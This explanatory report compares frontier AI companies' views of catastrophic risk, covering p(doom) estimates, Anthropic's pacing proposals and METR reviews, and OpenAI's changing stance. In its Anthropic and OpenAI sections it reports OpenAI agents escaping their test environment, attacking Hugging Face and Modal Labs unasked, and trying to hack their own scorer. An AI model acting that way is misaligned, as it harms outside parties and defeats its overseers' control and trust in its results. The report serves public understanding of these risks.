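# How frontier AI companies differ in their views of catastrophic risk

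## What is a company's view of catastrophic risk, and how can anyone tell?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Leaders and employees at five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) publicly disagree about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Some put that chance at 10 percent or more, others have called the worry nonsense, and several have changed their views.

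### The five companies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Its founders, its staff and outside investors including Amazon and Google own the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. A non-profit foundation still controls the business that grew out of it, and Microsoft holds a large stake in that business. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

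Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the merged laboratory and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2004. He is its chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes.

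This report calls the fifth company "xAI" because that is still the least confusing label for a record that goes back to 2023, when Elon Musk founded the company. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The unit took the name SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI but gave no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

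### Four things "the company's view" can mean

A company has no beliefs of its own, so any claim that Anthropic fears AI or that Meta doesn't is based on statements by the company's leaders, its official documents, statements by its safety staff, or its actions.

Leadership here means chief executives, founders, chief scientists and other senior executives. Their remarks are the easiest evidence to find, but they can differ even within one corporate group. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in late 2025 that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews while Google's do not. Leaders may also be less worried in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and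 "express fear privately" (quoted in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). This is one person's account, and he had just quit in protest. Others suspect the opposite bias, that alarming talk is a form of advertising. Outsiders can't easily correct for either bias.

Official documents are a steadier guide, since someone with authority has presumably approved the wording. The most important kind is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Blog posts and risk reports also count. In November 2025, OpenAI published an update that described the risks of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) as "potentially catastrophic". A company's documents may not match its leader's statements. Musk called AI humanity's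 "biggest existential threat" in 2014, yet the Future of Life Institute found nothing about extreme risks in xAI's public corporate communications.

Safety staff are the employees whose job is to study or reduce the dangers of the company's AI systems. Many of them work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. They are closest to the technical problem, and they usually speak for themselves in public. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so his resignation is evidence about Anthropic's researchers and only indirectly about its safety team. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed him, is a member of the safety staff and leads Anthropic's alignment science group.

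What a company releases, delays, funds and lobbies for is also evidence of its view, and companies can differ less in this conduct than in what their leaders say. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta say very different things about the danger, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Conduct alone is poor evidence of belief, however. Executives might drop a pledge because they doubt the danger, or because they fear it and expect less careful rivals to press on regardless. Coxon attributes the second motive to Anthropic.

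### Why the probabilities do not line up

The number people usually give for catastrophic risk is p(doom), their informal probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome. These figures are hard to compare, partly because "similarly terrible" is vague. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

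Two risk estimates from people at Anthropic are hard to compare because only one specifies an outcome and a deadline. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) at a public event in 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". He named no date or particular outcome. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably offering a rough split between good and bad rather than the odds of a specific disaster. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade".

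It is tempting to read 25% against 10% and conclude that the chief executive is the more worried of the two. The figures don't support that. Extinction within ten years is one way for extinction to happen, and extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so for any one person the probabilities must come in this order:

P(extinction within ten years) ≤ P(extinction ever) ≤ P(things go really, really badly)

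Hubinger gave a lower bound for the probability of extinction, while Amodei estimated the probability of a bad future, whether or not it ends in extinction. Suppose Amodei thinks that one in five of the bad futures ends in extinction, a fraction invented for this example. His figure for extinction would then be 5% with no deadline, half of Hubinger's lower bound. If he thinks four in five do, his figure would be 20%. Hubinger's answer to Amodei's question would have to be above 10% and could consistently be 40%, because it would also include permanent loss of control without extinction.

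A third difficulty is whether the figure assumes that anyone builds superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, made the assumption explicit. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", a remark that appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He was stating what he expects on a condition, and the overall risk also depends on how likely the condition is. Leaving other routes to extinction aside,

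P(extinction) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(extinction, if it is built)

Two researchers could both put p(doom), the chance that AI kills everyone, at 10% for the next decade. One might see a 20% chance of superintelligence in that time and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone. The other might see a 90% chance of superintelligence and about an 11% chance of it killing everyone. The first expects even odds of survival if superintelligence is built, while the second thinks alignment will most likely work. Whether safety researchers are optimists depends mostly on this difference, which p(doom) alone does not show.

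Press reports make the figures even less clear. Maxwell reproduces Hubinger's post in full but opens by giving his estimate as "a 10% chance" that holds "without proper safeguards". In the post, Hubinger puts the chance at more than 10% and attaches no such condition. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25% together, though at least Hinton's and Amodei's figures are estimates of different things.

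Some critics reject these numbers altogether. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, by the engineer Gold (2026), objects that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, that no field has a track record of predicting one, and that most people will take a percentage from someone with "alignment science" in their job title as an expert estimate. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who gives such figures himself, partly agrees, telling CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". These objections seem right about treating p(doom) as a forecast, but they are weaker against using it to compare what people at different companies believe. A researcher who says "more than 10%" has revealed something about their beliefs, even if the number is worthless as a prediction. The figures are too rough, though, for a difference between 10% and 15% to mean anything.

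### The model on sale and the model to come

In a safety report published in August 2026, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from research done by highly capable AI on its own. The company was less confident in this rating than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". A few weeks later Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%. A reader comparing the two might think that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had broken with the company's official position.

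Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to the BBC story in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He worried about later systems that improve themselves. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so progress keeps speeding up. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise judged that today's systems could not cause a loss of human control.

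The same person can honestly describe the risk as "low" and as "more than 10%" in the same week. The answer tends to depend on the type of source, because companies test existing models under their safety frameworks, while interviewers who ask for a p(doom) are asking about models that don't exist yet. Comparing one company's risk report with a podcast interview of another company's chief executive therefore makes the first company look calm and the second alarmed, whatever the people inside them believe. If AI research is accelerating, a "low" rating also goes out of date quickly, because it covers the models the company assessed and is little guide to later ones.

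### A first common yardstick

One text avoids several of these problems because everyone who signed it agreed to the same words. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by then. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) notes that "leaders from Meta have not signed".

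The Future of Life Institute's tally lists signers from the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and none from Meta. The longer list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page confirms this and also includes many safety staff. The job titles below come from that list.

| Company | Leaders who signed | Some of the safety and policy staff who signed |
|---|---|---|
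| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown | Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Samuel Bowman |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist), Mira Murati (chief technology officer), co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, board member Adam D'Angelo | Jan Leike (alignment team lead), Miles Brundage (head of policy research) |
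| Google DeepMind and Google | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer); from Google, James Manyika (senior vice-president) | Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving (alignment team leads), Victoria Krakovna |
| Meta | None | None named |
| xAI | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu | None named |

Two Meta employees are on the longer list: Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist, and Angie French, a director of marketing science. Neither was a leader of the company. Musk and Pichai are not on the list.

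People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 60% could both sign the statement in good conscience. It contains no date or remedy, and it leaves open whether the signer's own employer should be building the technology. A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Musk didn't sign, though he had been warning about AI for nearly a decade by then. For Meta, there is other evidence, since Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, called the idea of existential risk from AI "complete B.S." Some people on the list have also changed employers since. Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

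### The claim about safety teams

People who speak of "the labs' safety teams" as a bloc are making a testable claim, that safety staff at the AI companies form a single, optimistic group. A common reading is that they think the danger is manageable, since otherwise they would work somewhere else.

"Optimistic" could mean that they think catastrophe is unlikely, or that they think it is quite likely by default but expect their own work, or their employer's, to prevent it. The 2023 signatures are evidence against a strong version of the first reading, because people who led alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that used the word "extinction". The signatures are consistent with the second reading. Hubinger's post is evidence against both, since he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to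 have one, though he also believes the company is trying its best.

The claim would gain support if safety staff at different companies gave similar, low probabilities for the same outcome over the same period, or said that present methods will probably be enough. It would also gain support if they opposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities across companies so that safety work can keep up. Wide disagreement within a single safety team would count against the claim, as would public statements that no adequate plan exists. So would broad support among safety staff for "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 employee letter in which more than 1,300 AI workers asked the US government to support tools for pacing. Differences between companies would count against the "one group" half of the claim in particular, and could arise because people with similar beliefs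 about risk end up at the same employer, for whatever reason.

Evidence of what safety staff think has to come from the staff themselves. Altman's optimism or Amodei's alarm is at best a hint of a researcher's views, because it shows only what kind of company the researcher agreed to join. Staff who speak publicly are also an unrepresentative sample, because contradicting an employer takes some nerve, and people who have resigned can speak more freely than those who stayed. The best test would be an anonymous survey of the safety staff at all five companies, with a single question that specifies the outcome and the date.

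## Why does Anthropic build technology its leaders call dangerous?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and that it will be less dangerous if Anthropic is one of the builders. He explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November.

### The case for taking part

The argument has four steps:

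1. Many companies and governments are able to build powerful AI. If Anthropic stayed out, the others would carry on, and an authoritarian state might get there first.
2. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company at the front of the field can change how the others build.
4. A strong company at the front also speeds up the whole field, but this does less harm than the better practices do good.

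If all four hold, then

P(catastrophe, if Anthropic takes part) < P(catastrophe, if Anthropic stays out)

Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if Anthropic builds AI and 30% if it doesn't (figures invented for this example) would have good reason both to call AI dangerous and to keep building it. Amodei can therefore do both without contradicting himself, and critics who think he is wrong to build AI have to dispute a step in his argument.

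Amodei calls the third step the "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee AI better if it has detailed analyses of the risks. Competition for staff also puts pressure on other companies. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice swayed them. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account, which supports his strategy and doesn't name a specific practice. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite practices they don't much care about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts talent.

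Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the fourth step. A leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but it also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the tradeoff has been worthwhile, and adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company isn't in the lead. The footnote weakens the case for leading, because if Anthropic could improve its rivals' practices from second place, only the extra influence of first place can justify the extra acceleration. Mowshowitz makes a similar point. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little value in a race to spread them.

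### A risk that depends on choices

The second step, which Amodei cares about most, is that the probability of disaster depends on what developers do. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he made a similar point on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, telling the audience there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety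 and how it will go with an obsession with it.

This may look hard to square with the 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" that Amodei gave in 2025. The two fit together if the 25% is an average over careful and careless futures:

P(bad) = P(careful) × P(bad, if careful) + P(careless) × P(bad, if careless)

Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is 2% if developers are careful and 60% if they are careless, and there is a 40% chance they will be careless. The total risk is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 25%, which is Amodei's estimate. He has not published such a breakdown, but if he thinks along these lines, most of his 25% reflects how he expects developers to behave, and Anthropic exists to change that behaviour. He would then be optimistic about what careful developers can achieve, but much less so about whether developers will be careful.

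Critics mostly dispute the 2%. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he granted that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them. If they are much harder than that, he wrote, "things look rather grim for everyone". If the 2% were 40%, the formula would give 48%. Even if Anthropic then persuaded every developer to be careful, the risk would only fall to 40%, and accelerating the field to achieve that would be a much worse trade-off. Nobody has a good way to measure this number, since it concerns systems that don't exist yet. At least one senior member of Anthropic's safety staff, Evan Hubinger, seems less confident than Amodei that the company's methods will be enough.

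### From investing in safety to slowing down

Amodei's warnings became more urgent over 2026. On 26 January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI's risks, in which he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next by itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

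In June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted the US government to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI. He asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

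By September, Amodei had decided that investing in safety and asking for tests were no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that it had increased drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In January he had described AI building its own successors as a year or two away. Now he thought the early stages of recursive self-improvement were under way across the industry, including at Anthropic.

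The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the system that scored their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is a guess about how quickly capabilities will grow. There is firmer evidence that agents can be misaligned in this way, because OpenAI's agents had already behaved like this and Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

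He had not supported a slowdown earlier because, he said, the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

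His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access, check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

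The reaction to the plan offers some evidence for the race to the top. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed the plan within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive dissented. However, agreeing in public is easy, and none of the companies that agreed had yet slowed down as a result.

### What Anthropic asks of others and what it does alone

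In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for US legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also listed steps Anthropic was already taking. The table lists the principles, as Parekh summarises them, alongside what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports, including one in August 2026 |
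| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and training | Agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside each company, with employee-like access | Begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help improve its successors | Adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment |
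| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment if safety has not kept up | Delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models |

The delay moves the start of the next model's pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it and that he would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Losing six weeks is a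 significant competitive setback because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the far end of the range, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to attempt. A waiting period gives regulators a way to draw a line between the two. Under Anthropic's version, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately.

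The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not impressed by Anthropic's pledge. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calculates that if the point of no return is six generations of models away, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic, and the assumption that research stops during each wait is especially generous. The pledge covers only the new model, so Anthropic's researchers can continue with the previous one, and the true delay would be shorter.

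Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's answer follows from the first and third steps of his argument. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would continue and it would lose its influence over them. This is a serious reply, but the same reasoning would justify a one-day wait as easily as a 14-day one, and Amodei has not explained why Anthropic can't wait longer than 14 days. He proposes to deal with the problem through a law that would bind everyone.

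### Why Anthropic rates the present risk as low

Anthropic's official *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between the June and September essays, sounds far calmer than either. It concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment of the company's models in high-stakes settings was low.

Anthropic rates the risk as low partly because it thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It is less confident in its safeguards. If a model did have such hidden misalignment, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that the company could mitigate catastrophic harm. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the models being unable to do great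 damage in secret or having no hidden misalignment.

METR reviewed the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

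The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, published in November, of the danger from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can check less of the reasoning this time because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).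 Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster.

A low risk in July 2026 is compatible with Amodei's 25%, which also covers later models and other kinds of disaster, such as bioterrorism, that an assessment of misalignment leaves out. The effect of later models alone can be large. Let p₁ be the chance that the present generation of models causes a catastrophe, p₂ the chance that the next one does if the present one hasn't, and so on. Then

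P(catastrophe at some point) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

In another invented example, five generations have chances of 0.1%, 1%, 4%, 8% and 14%. An assessor looking at the first generation would rightly call the risk low, but the combined chance across all five is about 25%.

How fast the risk rises depends on why it is low now. If a model is safe because its developers aligned it well, they may be able to do the same for its successor. But if it just isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens as models improve. METR thought limited capability was the main reason. So although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, its agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds, and is consistent with Amodei's call for a slowdown a few weeks after the August report.

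### The promise to pause

Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included commitments to pause under certain conditions even if its competitors did not. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic dropped those commitments in February 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

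The removal is consistent with Anthropic's case for taking part, which is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company that stops alone mostly takes itself out of the race. Amodei still holds that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can make it safe.

But the argument overlooks that the old commitments said in advance when Anthropic would pause, so outsiders could tell whether it had kept its word. "We would stop" depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe at the time, when stopping may be very expensive and they have a strong incentive to believe that things are fine. The voluntary steps in the November essay also depend on the leaders' judgment at the time, since Amodei describes them as experiments and not permanent commitments.

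Anthropic has held back more in practice since it dropped the commitments, delaying training and pausing releases when none of its own rules clearly required it. This supports Amodei's claim that his company will make sacrifices for safety. It doesn't show that Anthropic would make a much larger sacrifice, and METR's findings suggest that the company is speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before.

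### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It mainly accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, despite the company's own warnings that such AI could escape human control and concentrate power. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

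Some signers had long expressed concern about extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who led an alignment team at Google DeepMind when he signed the 2023 extinction statement, also signed this one, as did xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. But so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. With views this different, they can't all have signed because they think Anthropic makes extinction more likely. Some may object mainly to its power or its marketing, which the statement also attacks.

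The wording also does not quite address Amodei's argument. The signers say Anthropic is unsafe. Amodei says the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, which could be true of an unsafe company if the others were worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, disputes that comparison. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". If they are right, the fourth step of Amodei's argument fails, because what Anthropic adds to the race outweighs any improvement in its rivals' habits. Adler was describing only people he knows, so his remark does not show how common the view is.

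A company spokesperson answered such critics in general terms, telling Nolan that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety and remains "true to our vision". Amodei's November essay addresses the charge of racing more directly. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one, and he proposes legal limits on recursive self-improvement that would also apply to Anthropic. But proposing future limits doesn't address the Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it.

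The organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's reply and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed, that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states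 should be free to go further in most areas.

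## How has OpenAI's stated view of the danger changed?

In 2015, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. In 2025 he predicted a manageable transition, and by July 2026 he was talking about the need to slow down. He usually describes the danger without giving a percentage, so it is hard to tell when his estimate of it has changed and when he has only changed his mind about what governments should do.

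### Warnings from 2015 to 2023

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Both statements appear in the journalist Lovely's collection of technology executives' remarks on extinction. The June remark sounds half-joking. The blog post reads as serious, but in it Altman ranks AI first for how bad the outcome could be and says little about how likely it is.

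In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Altman for his worst case. He answered, "Lights out for all of us." OpenAI wrote that year that it would proceed as if the risks were "existential", according to the Future of Life Institute. In May Altman urged the Senate to introduce federal licensing and external audits. Lovely points out that Altman, who was under oath, didn't mention extinction when senators asked him a similar question about the worst case. Two weeks later he signed the 2023 extinction statement, so the omission probably had more to do with the audience than with his beliefs.

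Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also published an essay in 2023 on governing superintelligence. They wanted strict oversight of systems with "power beyond any technology yet created" but warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology, as The Decoder reported. That November, days before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, Altman said "current models are fine" and "We don't need heavy regulation here." These remarks are consistent with the essay if he thought the danger lay in later systems.

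Another remark from the same month is harder to reconcile with what Altman said in 2015. "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," he said. "I think it's going to be great." This doesn't contradict "lights out", which was his answer about the worst case. But it is a much lower estimate of the risk than his "probably, most likely" in 2015, if he meant both literally.

### The calmer years

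Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" named only one risk, changes to employment. In December he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability, would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". He said many of the safety concerns would come later, in the long stretch between AGI and superintelligence.

Some OpenAI staff were less calm. Jan Leike, the alignment lead, complained when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

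The clearest change in policy came in May 2025, when Altman told Congress that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier he had asked for licences. He could have changed his position on licensing without changing his estimate of the danger, for instance because he had come to fear Chinese competition or slow regulators. But he also sounded less worried about the danger itself in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society "adapts quickly".

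OpenAI's official position was gloomier than its chief executive's. In its November 2025 text, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It asked for research to inform that decision, but did not ask for a slowdown. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it. The text suggests that OpenAI's view of how bad things could get had changed little since 2023, even as Altman's tone softened.

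As late as 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the future "won't be all bad or all good". He called OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry". In June, OpenAI still described itself as optimistic, though "clear-eyed about the risks".

Two ideas in *Our principles* became more important later in the year. Altman expected periods when companies and governments would have to solve serious alignment problems together "before proceeding further with our work", and he feared that a handful of companies would control superintelligence. He repeated that fear in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that he told the same interviewer he worried about AI escaping human control.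 When Altman talks about people staying in control of the future, he means control over powerful companies as well as over AI.

### Two escapes and two pauses

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which later helped persuade Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their locked environment, reached the open internet and also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said he had discussed with the White House the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July 2026 employee letter.

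Altman told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden" against the new capabilities. Society's ability to adapt had been his reason for calm a year earlier, but now he doubted that it could adapt fast enough. Of all his shifts since 2023, this one looks most like a real change in his estimate of the danger, because he drew the opposite conclusion from the same consideration soon after new evidence had arrived.

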